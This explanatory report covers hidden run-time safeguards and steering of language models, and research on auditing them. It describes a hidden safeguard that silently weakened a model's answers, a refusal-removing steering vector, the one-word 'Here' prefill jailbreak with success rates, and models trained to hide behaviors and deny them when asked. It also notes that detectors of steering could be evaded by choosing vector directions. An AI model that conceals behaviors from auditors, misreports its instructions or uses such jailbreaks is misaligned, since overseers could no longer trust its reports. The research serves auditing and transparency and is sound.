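Anthropic's wording, "such as", did not specify which of the three methods it was using or whether it combined them. Customers could not have told the methods apart, because text that the server adds to a prompt is as invisible from outside as a vector added to the activations. Anthropic's published system prompts would not have helped, since they are incomplete.

Parameter-efficient fine-tuning, or PEFT, trains a small set of extra numbers and leaves the model's own weights unchanged. The term covers soft prompts, which is why it echoes the title of Lester and colleagues' paper. The best-known form is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which adds the product of two narrow matrices to a weight matrix $W$:

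$$W' = W + BA = W + \sum_{i=1}^{r} b_i a_i^{\top}$$

Here $b_i$ is a column of $B$, $a_i^{\top}$ is a row of $A$, and $r$ is the rank, often about 16. Each term has the same form as the rank-one edit that GPT-6 Astra made to Qwen, so a LoRA adapter on a layer's MLP steers along $r$ directions at once. For a square matrix of width 4,096, a rank-16 adapter has 131,072 numbers, less than 1% as many as the matrix. A server can keep the adapter in memory and apply it only to flagged requests.

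The methods differ in what Anthropic's own staff could learn from a log. Suppose a customer complains that Fable 5 wrote a poor data loader for a training run:

| Method | What a useful log would hold | What staff could read | How to test its effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt modification | The final text sent to the model | The whole intervention | Rerun without the added text, or without one line |
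| Steering vector | The vector's checksum, layer, coefficient and token positions | The texts used to make the vector | Rerun with the coefficient at zero |
| PEFT | The adapter's checksum and scale, and the version of the base model | The training examples and objective | Rerun with the adapter off |

If the added text were "Give a correct but basic answer and do not suggest optimizations", a support engineer could understand its intent in seconds. If it were a steering vector or an adapter instead, the engineer would find an identifier and have to look up its purpose in an internal register. All three would still need testing, and if several were active at once, switching them off one at a time could give misleading results, as with Grok's two sets of instructions.

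Text added to a prompt may not stay secret. The model processes it along with everything else, so a persistent user might get the model to repeat it, as Ásgeir Thor Johnson did with Claude's system prompt in 2025. A steering vector contains no words to repeat, so a developer that wants to hide an intervention has a reason to choose a vector, which its own staff will find harder to review.

Whichever method Anthropic used, its software first had to classify a request as being about frontier model development. The server could have returned that classification to the customer as a one-word label without revealing the method or its strength. Anthropic chose to leave it out of the response, and could have done so with any of the three methods.

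### The early prototypes

Section 7.6 of Anthropic's revised *System Card* (2026) discusses the hidden safeguards under model welfare, the question of whether a model has interests that deserve consideration. It describes the original design as "runtime modification of Claude's capabilities". Early prototypes caused repeated reasoning failures in deployed copies of Mythos 5. Anthropic describes the result as apparent distress and compares the failures to "answer thrashing", a problem it had documented in an earlier model, in which the model goes back and forth between answers while it reasons.

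Anthropic then tracked signs of distress using outward markers and probes on the model's activations. It found no more of these signs in the launched version than in the model without the safeguards. It also interviewed Claude models after giving them internal documents about the design. Mythos 5's replies raised several concerns, and Anthropic believes it had resolved the main ones by launch.

Section 7.6 doesn't identify the method behind the failures. A steering vector with too large a coefficient could have caused them, since strong steering tends to damage a model's output in general, but so could a badly trained adapter. Either way, the failures show that it was difficult to weaken one skill without disturbing the rest of the model. Someone reading the model's reasoning could have noticed the thrashing, so Anthropic probably made the safeguard harder to detect when it removed that symptom.

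These measurements cover the model's apparent distress and don't show how much worse the customers' answers were. The original passage predicted minimal impact on behavior beyond the intended effect, according to the longer quotation in Mowshowitz. The revised card's changelog doesn't mention removing any test of the weakened answers.

The changelog does mention a deleted footnote on the alignment of models with the earlier safeguards, from a section on the risk that Claude might undermine research at other AI developers on its own initiative. Mowshowitz notes the tension between this concern and the new restrictions. A customer whose training code came back subtly worse could not have told whether the cause was a misbehaving model or Anthropic's deliberate safeguard.

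### What a customer's records would have shown

Anthropic published the revised card on June 11. Under Section 1.5, the apps send a flagged request to the latest Opus model, which was Opus 4.8 at the time, and tell the user. The API blocks the request and returns a refusal category, and developers can choose to have another model answer automatically. By mid-June, Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* listed the category `frontier_llm`.

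The table compares what an API customer's logs would contain for one flagged request. The hidden-safeguard column follows from the original card, according to which Fable 5 itself kept answering.

| Field | Hidden safeguard | Visible, no fallback | Visible, with fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model named | Fable 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
| Stop reason | As for any finished answer | `refusal` | As for any finished answer |
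| Content | An answer, possibly weaker | Empty, if blocked at the start | A marker naming both models, then Opus's answer |
| Reason | None | `frontier_llm` | None in mid-June; `frontier_llm` by November |
| Usage record | One ordinary attempt | The declined attempt | Both attempts |

With the hidden safeguard, a customer could have kept a complete and accurate log of the exchange and still had no evidence of the intervention. With the visible fallback, anyone with an API key can also send the same request to Opus 4.8 and compare the answers. Customers could not have tested the hidden safeguard this way, because they could not request Fable 5 with it on or off.

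Customers can still overlook a switch to the fallback model. The November version of Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* explains that once a conversation has fallen back, the server may send later turns straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no marker, so software that searches only for markers will miss them. If a streamed reply is blocked partway through, its opening message has already named Fable 5, so a program that records the model's name from that message will attribute Opus's text to Fable 5.

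Evaluators also had trouble identifying which model had done each task. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, recorded the switch between models in a separate log event and not in the answer, so testers had to search the logs to find out. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of coding tasks, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 84.3% and Mythos 5 scored 88.0%, and that 20.9% of Fable's trials had fallen back to Opus 4.8. If the safeguard had been hidden, outside testers would have seen only the lower score.

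Anthropic held the evidence about answers from the first two days. Customers had to let the company keep their prompts and outputs for 30 days to use Fable 5, so its staff could have rerun a disputed request without the safeguard until early July. The announcement of the reversal, which Mowshowitz quotes in full, gave customers no way to find out which earlier answers the safeguard had weakened. Outsiders had little time to run their own tests because access to both models stopped on June 12 after a US export-control directive, as Bike4Mind's *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* records. When Fable 5 came back, it had the visible version of the safeguard.

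### Later documents

The revised card is a less complete record of the episode than the original. Anthropic notes in the changelog that it replaced its description of the first safeguards, but Section 1.5 no longer lists the three methods, and Section 7.6 has only the phrase about runtime modification. Someone who downloads the card today would need a copy of the old passage, from a blog for example, to learn that the methods included steering vectors.

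Anthropic's current help page, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, says that the checks will "visibly fall back" and describes the restricted area as a narrow set of tasks. Its examples no longer include pretraining pipelines and now include low-level code for certain non-standard chips. The checks cover everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a document the user didn't write can trigger a block.

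The page also gives some evidence on whether a visible safeguard has to be broad. In June, Anthropic didn't charge for requests that it blocked before any output. By September it was charging for them in three categories, including frontier model development, because false positives there were rare. Anthropic gives no rate, but it was evidently confident enough to bill customers for the mistakes. Charging for blocked requests also makes probing more expensive, which addresses part of the problem that led Anthropic to hide the safeguard. This doesn't show that a precise visible classifier was possible on June 9, and Anthropic had said it hid the safeguard partly for speed.

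The next card, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, is dated September 1. Its introduction describes safeguards that block tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. The table of contents lists a section on the effects of fallback but none on hidden safeguards or runtime modification. This omission is only weak evidence that Anthropic has stopped using them, because the June disclosure was just a few sentences long and had no heading of its own.

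## What testers without weight access can find

Claude Fable 5's customers had no unmodified version to compare its answers with. Even if an outside tester had an unmodified copy of a steered model and could send it any text, almost certainly no prompt would put the copy in the same internal state as the steered version. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves this for exact matches only, so a tester may still be able to get similar behavior from a prompt.

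### States that no prompt produces

The activation at a given layer and token is a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A model with a limited context length accepts a finite number of prompts, so prompts can reach only a finite number of these points. Steering moves an activation away from one of them by adding $v$. (The coefficient is part of $v$ here.)

Let $h_i(s)$ be the activation at token $i$ of prompt $s$, and $h_k(s')$ the activation at token $k$ of another prompt $s'$. If the model's weights and the steering vector are random draws from a smooth distribution, such as a normal one, then

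$$P\big(h_i(s) + v = h_k(s')\big) = 0$$

The proof works as follows:

1. Write the gap between the two states as a function of the weights $\Theta$ and the vector: $g(\Theta, v) = \lVert h_k(s'; \Theta) - h_i(s; \Theta) - v \rVert^2$. The states match only where $g$ is zero.
2. The function $g$ is real-analytic, which means that near every point it equals its own Taylor series. This requires the MLP to use a smooth function such as GELU or tanh.
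3. A real-analytic function that is not zero everywhere is zero only on a set of measure zero. A random draw has no chance of hitting such a set, just as a random point on a sheet of paper has no chance of falling exactly on a given curve.
4. With $v = 0$, $g$ is the gap between two unsteered prompts. Nikolaou and colleagues had already shown that this gap is not zero everywhere, so neither is $g$.
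5. Each pair of prompts therefore has zero probability of matching. There are only countably many pairs, so the probability that any of them matches is also zero.

Deployed models and steering vectors aren't random, so Mishra and colleagues extend the result. Nikolaou and colleagues had shown that different prompts still lead to different states after a finite number of ordinary training steps. The vector is harder to handle because a difference of averages depends on the weights and is not a separate random draw. The gap is still real-analytic in the weights, but step 4 needs a new argument.

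They supply it by constructing one setting of the weights where the gap is not zero. When the two tokens are at different positions, for example, they set nearly all the weights to zero, so that an activation depends only on its position. The states can then match only if the texts in one contrast set all have the same length and the texts in the other set all share a different length. They assume that the texts vary in length and wording, and that each set has at least two texts.

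Turner and colleagues' vector from the pair "Love" and "Hate" shows why the last condition matters. Adding it to the activation for "Hate" with a coefficient of 1 gives exactly the activation for "Love". But even when someone picks a vector to match the states at one token, the states almost certainly differ at the next.

### Exact states and similar behavior

The theorem would also hold for a steering vector a billionth as long, which would hardly ever change a word of the output. So even if no prompt can produce the steered model's internal state, a prompt might still produce the same behavior. The claim in one of the paper's captions that no real prompt exhibits the steered behavior is therefore too strong.

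Behavior depends on how close a prompt can get, which Mishra and colleagues leave for future work. There are enough prompts to make a close match possible in principle. A vocabulary of 128,000 tokens gives about $10^{5107}$ prompts of 1,000 tokens, and it takes at least $10^{4096}$ points to cover a 4,096-dimensional ball so that everywhere in it is within a tenth of the radius of one of them. But the model may not spread the prompts out that way.

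Their experiments used three small chat models, with 0.5 to 1 billion parameters, and two steering vectors. One vector stops a model from refusing harmful requests and the other gives it an "evil" personality. An algorithm called SipIt reconstructs a prompt from activations one position at a time, trying every token in the vocabulary and keeping the one whose activation matches. It recovered the original prompts from unsteered activations, but with steered activations it found no match at the first token for any model or prompt. When they took the nearest tokens anyway, they mostly got the original prompt back, and running it produced the ordinary, unsteered reply. SipIt considers only prompts of the original length, so a longer prompt might produce activations closer to the steered ones.

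They also put up to 64 examples of harmful requests with compliant answers before a new request. With 32 or more examples, a small Llama model often stopped refusing, as it did under steering, but its activations were further from the steered ones than with no examples. In another test, they told the model to copy a steered reply. It did so word for word, but its activations still did not match the steered ones. Prompts can therefore produce the same behavior as steering, or even the same text, with different activations.

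The most striking example is also the simplest. Mishra and colleagues forced the model's reply to begin with the word "Here" and counted how often it went on without a standard refusal phrase. They ran 572 harmful requests on each model:

| Model | No intervention (%) | Reply starts with "Here" (%) | Steering (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8 | 92.8 | 99.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 98.1 | 100 |
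| Gemma 3 1B | 47.7 | 77.4 | 100 |
| Llama-3-8B with extra safety training | 0 | 0 | 91.0 |

Searching for refusal phrases is a crude test, since a reply can avoid them and still be useless. But the bottom row supports the paper's advice to report steering and prompting results separately. The extra training, which taught the model to resist disturbances to its activations, blocked the one-word trick but not the steering vector. Someone who breaks a model's safety training by steering it hasn't shown that ordinary users can do the same with text. Similarly, a tester who finds nothing wrong with the unsteered copy can't vouch for the steered version. It is better to test the steered version directly, and the theorem doesn't limit testers who can send text to it.

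### Searching for hidden behaviors

In 2024, Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-box access is insufficient for rigorous AI audits* that auditors need access to a model's internals and to information about how the developer built it ("outside-the-box" access). There was then little systematic evidence on how much each kind of access helps. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) provides some, and in its tests the best tools didn't need access to the internals.

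Researchers trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, such as subtly favoring Russia's interests in policy discussions or deferring to users who are wrong. They trained half the versions on sample conversations that showed the behavior and half on invented documents that described it. They then trained every version not to reveal the behavior when asked. The milder method used only examples of replies that kept the behavior hidden, and the stronger one also penalized replies that revealed it. The 56 versions cover every combination of behavior, training source and secrecy method.

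The auditor, an AI agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the model and use one extra tool before making ten guesses about the hidden behavior. Sheshadri and colleagues ran each combination 16 times and counted a run as a success if any guess was right.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Access needed | Success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | Text | 35.5 |
| Summaries of automated test conversations | Text | 30.9 |
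| Unusual text formats, with the agent writing each prompt | Text, with control over its format | 34.5–35.0 |
| Starting the model's replies for it, with a helper model | Text, with control over its format | 51.6 |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with a helper model | Text, with control over its format | 53.2 |
| Having the model continue raw text, with a helper model | Text, with control over its format | 58.0 |
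| Steering the model toward honesty | Changing activations | 22.3 |

The helper model wrote many varied prompts at once and returned all the results. This helped more than the text formats did, because the agent used the formats badly on its own. In two thirds of the runs that offered raw text completion without a helper, the agent never tried it.

One hidden behavior was to give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic. When the helper had the model write the user's side of conversations, the model produced users who said they worked at Anthropic. The agent then compared how the model treated people from different AI labs and found the behavior in 15 of 16 runs on one model and 14 of 16 on another. None of the tools that use activations helped with this behavior.

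Those tools did help with some other models. On one that was skeptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in one of 16 runs with chat alone and in eight with a sparse autoencoder, whose features pointed to AI governance. It succeeded in 14 with activation oracles, which describe activations in words much as the readers for steering vectors do. But with two of the text tools, it succeeded in 15 runs each.

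Honesty steering did the most harm. The steered model often described faults it did not have, so the agent spent its limited effort on false leads. Access to activations did not help the agent when it couldn't tell signal from noise.

Success depended even more on how the model had learned the behavior. On models trained on documents, the best text tool had a success rate of 86.6% with the milder secrecy training and 82.6% with the stronger. On models trained on conversations with the stronger secrecy training, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%, and no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. A developer that wanted to hide a behavior would presumably train on conversations with the stronger secrecy training.

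Sheshadri and colleagues trained these behaviors into the weights, without using a steering vector or hidden prompt. The agent would use the same method on a behavior that an operator had added with a vector or prompt, but its success rates might differ. An operator who adds a line to a system prompt doesn't usually train the model not to disclose it.

### A better honesty vector

The poor result for honesty steering was largely due to the particular vector used. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, fitted a new vector for the same Llama model. They wrote 50 scenarios in which the model has made a specific mistake and the affected user asks about it. A system prompt told the model either to report the mistake truthfully or to deflect. They trained a classifier to separate the activations of the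 honest replies from those of the dishonest ones, and used the classifier's direction as the vector.

They also changed how the vector is applied. The original tool added the same amount to every token. One of the new methods checks how far each activation $h$ already points along the direction $v$, scaled to length one, and changes it only if the value is below the classifier's threshold $m$:

$$h' = \begin{cases} h + (t - v \cdot h)\,v & \text{if } v \cdot h < m \\ h & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

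Here $t$ is a target value on the honest side. A token that already looks honest passes through unchanged. The other new method reflects the activation across the threshold, so it shifts activations just below the threshold only slightly.

Herbster and colleagues gave the AuditBench agent this tool to audit the models trained on documents. The agent found the hidden behavior about 83% to 91% of the time, compared with 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool and 42% to 44% without steering. The researchers credit both the new examples and the new way of applying the vector, but this comparison doesn't separate their effects.

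The gain is large, but it only brought steering roughly level with the best text tool, which had already reached 82.6% and 86.6% on these easier models. Herbster and colleagues report no results for the models trained on conversations, where a new tool would be most valuable.

The vector came from the model before the model learned any hidden behavior, and it still worked afterward. An auditor could therefore fit a vector on a trusted version of a model and apply it to a later, untrusted version, provided they can change that version's activations.

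### An open model as a stand-in

A tester who can't see inside a closed model might study an open one and hope that the findings carry over. *Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study from Meta, measured how often they do, using 11 models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. It left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because the method needs token probabilities, which those models don't give users.

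The main test was BoolQ, a set of true-or-false questions about short passages. For each prompt $x$ they computed how strongly a model leaned toward "true", and then how much that changed when they deleted sentence $i$:

$$\ell(x) = \log P(\text{true} \mid x) - \log P(\text{false} \mid x), \qquad \Delta\ell_i = \ell(x) - \ell(x \text{ without sentence } i)$$

The first number measures the model's answer, and the second measures how much the answer depends on that sentence. For every pair of models, $r^2$ is the share of the variation in one model's numbers that a straight-line fit to the other's explains. The median $r^2$ was 0.718 for answers, 0.451 for the effect of deleting sentences, and 0.168 for the effect of deleting single words. Two models can both answer "true" and still rely on different parts of the passage.

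Some of this gap comes from pooling the questions, because models that usually answer correctly will agree on which answers are "true" and which are "false". The two medians were much closer when the questions were separated by correct answer, at 0.498 and 0.428 for "true" and 0.407 and 0.429 for "false". On the questions that both models got right, they agreed more on the effects of sentences than on the strength of their answers, but their agreement on sentences was still only moderate.

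On some prompts, testers can use an open model to find which sentence most influences a closed model's answer. Qwen 2.5-14B was the best open stand-in for GPT-4o. On the third of prompts where one sentence strongly supported the answer, Qwen identified GPT-4o's most influential sentence 82% of the time, compared with 29% for chance and 63% for picking the sentence that shared the most words with the question. On the other prompts, Qwen was right 47% of the time, a difference that an overall average would hide.

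Looking inside the open model helped less than one might expect from that level of access. The open models' attention patterns, which record how much each token draws on earlier ones, were very similar, with a median $r^2$ of 0.904. But one model's attention explained almost none of the effect of deleting a sentence on another model, with a median of 0.002. A tester who saw two models attending to the same words could easily conclude, wrongly, that they reason in the same way.

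Chlenski and colleagues also used GEPA, the optimizer from the chess benchmark, to fit a system prompt to each model for judging whether one statement follows from another. When they ran each prompt on the other ten models, accuracy fell by 1.4% on average compared with the recipient's ordinary prompt. The chess prompts and those of Oved and colleagues transferred better. This result is weak evidence about prompt transfer in general, because each search ran for only 20 steps and the test covered one task with 400 questions.

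A more worrying result for auditors is that replacing the system prompt with one of ten alternatives changed different models' answers in largely unrelated ways (mean $r^2$ of 0.092). In Alfageeh and colleagues' tests, the share of a prompt that could be removed also depended on the model. An auditor should therefore ablate an operator's system prompt on the closed model itself, not on an open stand-in. Chlenski and colleagues leave steering vectors for future work.

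### Asking the model whether it is being steered

If a model could report that someone was steering it, a tester could ask. Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven open models to do this. They added steering vectors for 500 concepts to each model's activations at the last token of the prompt, about two thirds of the way through the layers. The model had to report whether someone had added a vector and, if so, which concept it represented. The training also included random vectors, unmodified activations, and prompts that suggested the wrong concept.

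They then tested the models on 121 new concepts. The table shows four of the seven models. None of the seven gave a false positive on unmodified activations.

| Model | Detection before training (%) | Detection after training (%) | Names the right concept (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9 | 95.5 | 71.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.0 | 90.8 | 78.2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 1.7 | 86.9 | 68.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 8.1 | 43.3 | 29.1 |

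The false-alarm rate of zero comes from 125 trials per model, so the true rate could still be about 2%. False alarms occurred in other conditions. Gemma mistook 6% of random vectors for concepts, and its false-alarm rate was 4% to 6% in a test of different token positions. When trained and tested on vectors added a quarter of the way through its layers, it reported steering every time, even when there was none.

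The detector also misses many vectors. The theory behind it treats ordinary activations as a bell-shaped cloud with covariance $\Sigma$, which describes how much they vary in each direction. The strength of the signal is then

$$\text{SNR} = \alpha \sqrt{v^{\top} \Sigma^{-1} v}$$

A vector is easier to detect when its coefficient $\alpha$ is larger or when it points in a direction where activations normally vary little. In Gemma, detection rose from 0% at a coefficient of 0.5 to 56% at 1 and 94% at 2. Testers could therefore miss an operator's steering when the coefficient is small.

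Detection depended on a vector's direction as much as its strength. The training vectors came from differences between averages. Fonseca Rivera and Africa made other vectors in nine ways and gave them all the same length. Gemma detected 64% to 96% of those with a cosine of about 0.7 or more to the training vectors, but at most 9% of those with a cosine below 0.3. The researchers conclude that the model learned to recognize certain directions rather than unusual activations in general. A developer who wanted to hide a vector from such a detector could look for one that has the intended effect but points in a different direction from the training vectors.

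The training cut Gemma's score on school math problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the training's changes by a tenth kept detection intact but raised the score to only 33.2%. Even without steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests after training, up from 1%. Detecting a vector didn't help the models resist it. When the researchers steered five models toward wrong answers to factual questions, the trained versions gave the intended wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals.

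An outside tester can't train someone else's model to detect steering vectors. Asking an untrained model whether it is being steered is close to useless, since none of the seven models detected more than 8.1% of the vectors before training. A commercial chatbot's denial is therefore very weak evidence that nobody is steering it. Grok's contradictory explanations in May 2025 also show that a model's account of its own instructions can be very unreliable.

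Fonseca Rivera and Africa worry more that a model could notice when evaluators steer it to bring out hidden behavior, and respond strategically. So far there is little sign that noticing would help the model, because the versions trained to detect steering were easier to steer. But the detection training was short and needed few resources, so a developer might want to check for the ability before relying on an audit that uses steering.

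### What wider access would add

These experiments support Casper and colleagues' conclusion less simply than their title suggests. Auditors with text access and good tools did very well on some models, but the same tools failed on others, as did tools that use activations. According to Mishra and colleagues, later work by Che and colleagues treats black-box testing as a lower bound on what can go wrong. This is sensible, because failing to find a problem through text access doesn't show that none exists.

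A developer could widen access in several ways without handing over the weights:

- **Control over text format.** The best tools in AuditBench started the model's replies or dropped the chat template, which many chat services don't allow. Opening this to everyone would make tricks like the forced "Here" easier, so a developer might offer it only to approved auditors.
- **Token probabilities.** Outsiders can't check whether an open model is a fair stand-in for Claude or GPT-5 with Chlenski and colleagues' method, because the companies don't provide the probabilities it needs.
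- **Changing activations.** With a server like vLLM-Lens, an auditor could apply an honesty vector, but would also need activations from an earlier version of the model to fit it.
- **A version without the artifact.** The developer or operator could let an auditor send the same request with the steering vector, soft prompt or added text switched on and off.

Auditors could best tell whether an optimized prompt or steering vector causes a behavior by comparing the model's replies with it switched on and off. They would only need to send test questions and read the replies, without seeing the prompt or vector itself. This test takes little effort, and it would have quickly settled customers' doubts about Fable 5's first safeguards.

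Whether an auditor can insist on any of this is a legal question. Even a willing developer would have to persuade the auditor that the "off" version has no steering, because a vector written into the weights would be present in both the "on" and "off" versions.

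## What EU rules require providers to document and open

The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, gives regulators some rights of this kind. It covers general-purpose AI models, such as the GPT and Gemini families, and AI systems, which are products built with them. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), contains the current definitions. A provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market under its own name, and a deployer uses a system in its work. The developer of a model is therefore its provider, an operator who sells a chatbot built on that model is the provider of a system, and a business that buys the chatbot is a deployer.

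System prompts and other run-time changes usually belong to the system, whereas the documentation rules now in force mostly concern the model. The rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, would cover run-time changes better, but they do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment from July, postponed them because the technical standards that companies need were late. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives these dates:

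| Rules | Start date |
|---|---|
| Duties of developers of general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 |
| Enforcement of those duties | August 2, 2026 |
| Ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images | December 2, 2026 |
| High-risk systems in listed uses, including hiring | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

### What a model's developer must record

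Article 53 of the Act requires developers to keep technical documentation up to date. Prighter's *Annex XI* lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, use policies, release date, architecture, number of parameters and information about its training. System prompts, soft prompts and steering are not on the list. A developer could probably complete the basic entries without mentioning a steering vector that its server applies to every reply.

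Developers of the most powerful models, which the Act treats as posing "systemic risk", must also describe adaptations such as alignment and fine-tuning, and explain how the software components around the model feed into one another. A trained adapter clearly counts as fine-tuning, and a soft prompt probably does too. A steering vector could count as an adaptation, and code that inserts text into requests is a software component. But the annex requires only a description, so the developer would not have to include the exact text or the vector.

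Article 53 also requires developers to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations. A hidden safeguard that weakens answers, like the first one in Claude Fable 5, would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. Developers who release a model under a free and open-source license do not have to provide either set of documents unless the model poses systemic risk, so a company using an open model may receive neither.

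The Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted for the Commission in July 2025, is a voluntary way to meet these duties. Its Transparency chapter has a Model Documentation Form for recording the information the Act requires. The form may make the record tidier, but it can't create a legal duty to log run-time changes.

The July amendment mentions one kind of run-time change, in its ban on systems that make non-consensual intimate images. Providers of systems that could foreseeably produce such images need reasonable safeguards, and a recital (an explanatory passage without binding force) gives "runtime prompt guardrails" as an example. The recital doesn't mention steering, but its list is only illustrative. A provider who relies on a guardrail prompt would be wise to keep dated copies, though the amendment doesn't explicitly require them.

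### What outside evaluators can open

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) covers models with systemic risk. Companies that sign it must have independent outside evaluators test these models, according to the encyclopedia article *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. A company can skip this testing if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

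The "similarly safe" exemption handles run-time changes poorly because it relies partly on comparable benchmark scores, which would barely change if a vector were applied to a small share of requests. The Code is also voluntary, so evaluators can't use it to force a developer to give them access to activations.

The Act gives the right of access to the European Commission. Under *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, can evaluate a model to judge compliance when the developer's documents are not enough, or to investigate systemic risks. It can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. The Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

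The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), in force since August, spells out what this can include:

- APIs and internal access
- source code and model weights
- the infrastructure that hosts the model
- access "to inspect and modify the system state during interaction with the model"

Activations are a large part of a model's state while it processes text, so although the regulation doesn't use the word, the natural reading is that the Commission can ask to read and change them. It can also ask for every level of access that the developer's own employees have. For example, if an engineer can set a steering coefficient to zero, the Commission can request the same control.

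These are powers to request access, and each request must specify the technical means, the components and the time limit. A request that left out the hosting infrastructure could miss a vector or prompt that the server adds at run time, because neither would show up in the weights. The AI Office may first hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about its internal safeguards, which would be a good time to ask for a list of run-time changes.

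The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging that would track its access. This makes it harder for the developer to recognize the evaluators' requests and treat them differently. If turning off this logging also stops the server from recording which vector and coefficient it applied, the evaluators will have to record these themselves.

### What the AI Office can demand

The AI Office can demand documents without testing the model. Under *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (SpringLex, 2024), the Commission may request the documentation that developers must keep and any other information it needs to assess compliance. The Commission could therefore ask whether and how a developer steers a model, but it could not get an old prompt that the developer had deleted.

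The July amendment extended the Office's powers over finished products. The Office now supervises most systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, which should include Anthropic's Claude apps. It also supervises systems built into very large online platforms, which covers Grok's replies on X. For these systems, the Office can order access and explanations, inspect business premises in the EU, question staff, and order companies to keep all the data and documents needed to check compliance.

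A retention order could have preserved much of the evidence that outsiders lacked in the Grok case, but only if it had come before the failure. The Office can also use its powers to enforce the Act's other duties, but few of these apply to an ordinary chatbot. The chatbot's provider must tell people that they are talking to an AI, for example, but doesn't have to keep a history of its system prompts.

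### When a modifier becomes a provider

An operator that changes a general-purpose model can become the provider of a new one and take on a developer's duties. The European Commission (2025) set out the test in its guidelines on general-purpose models. The change must significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission presumes that it does when the computing power used for the modification exceeds a third of what the original training used:

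$$C_{\text{modification}} > \tfrac{1}{3}\, C_{\text{original}}$$

An operator who can't find or estimate the original figure uses a fixed one, which the law firm Freshfields gives as a third of $10^{25}$ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of $10^{23}$ for others.

None of the three artifacts comes anywhere near the lower figure, about $3.3 \times 10^{22}$. As a rule of thumb, running a model takes two operations per parameter for each token, and training it takes six. For a model with 8 billion parameters, rough estimates are:

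| Artifact | Work | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hard prompt, written by hand | None | 0 |
| Hard prompt, optimized | 7,000 test runs of 2,000 tokens | $2 \times 10^{17}$ |
| Soft prompt | 100 training passes over 50 texts of 300 tokens | $7 \times 10^{16}$ |
| Steering vector | One run over 100 texts of 300 tokens | $5 \times 10^{14}$ |

The most compute-intensive of these uses about 1/150,000 of the threshold. An operator would have to train the model on about 700 billion tokens to reach the threshold by ordinary fine-tuning.

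Published accounts differ on whether a modification that uses little compute could ever make the modifier a provider. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) describes a case-by-case assessment with the one-third rule as a presumption. A vector that stops a model from refusing harmful requests might then qualify, since it could change the systemic risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ*, however, states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances, specifically when they pass the one-third mark. The FAQ is probably the better guide to how the Commission will act, so operators can expect to stay outside the rule with all three artifacts.

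Computing power is a poor measure of how much a modification changes a model. GPT-6 Astra, for example, greatly improved a small Qwen model's math by changing very few weights. The threshold is still practical, because an operator can calculate it in advance and most small companies can ignore it. Even above the threshold, the new provider's duties cover only the modification (Orrick, *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models*, 2025). The test never applies to the original developer, because all of its later changes belong to the same model's lifecycle.

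Becoming the provider of a high-risk system is much easier and does not depend on computing power. Under Article 25, a company takes over as provider of a general-purpose system if it changes the system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. One sentence in a system prompt telling a general chatbot to rank job applicants could be enough.

### Three artifacts in a hiring tool

Suppose a company downloads an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters and sells a tool that ranks job applicants. The tool is a high-risk system and the company is its provider, with or without an artifact. Once the rules apply in December 2027, the company must write the technical documentation before it starts selling the tool, and then keep it current. The European Commission's *Annex IV* lists the contents, starting with the tool's intended purpose, its version and the software it needs. If the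 company adds each artifact in turn, the entries would look something like this:

| Entry in the documentation | Hard prompt | Soft prompt | Steering vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the company used or modified the model | The prompt's role, and how the company wrote or optimized it | The fitting method and objective | The method, layer and coefficient |
| Data | Any examples used to choose the wording | Source and selection of the fitting texts | Source and selection of both sets of texts |
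| Software versions | The code that assembles the request | The server, with embedding input switched on | The server and the steering plug-in |
| Planned changes | Expected edits to the wording | Expected refits | The range of coefficients |
| Tests | Accuracy and possible discrimination, with dated and signed logs | The same | The same |

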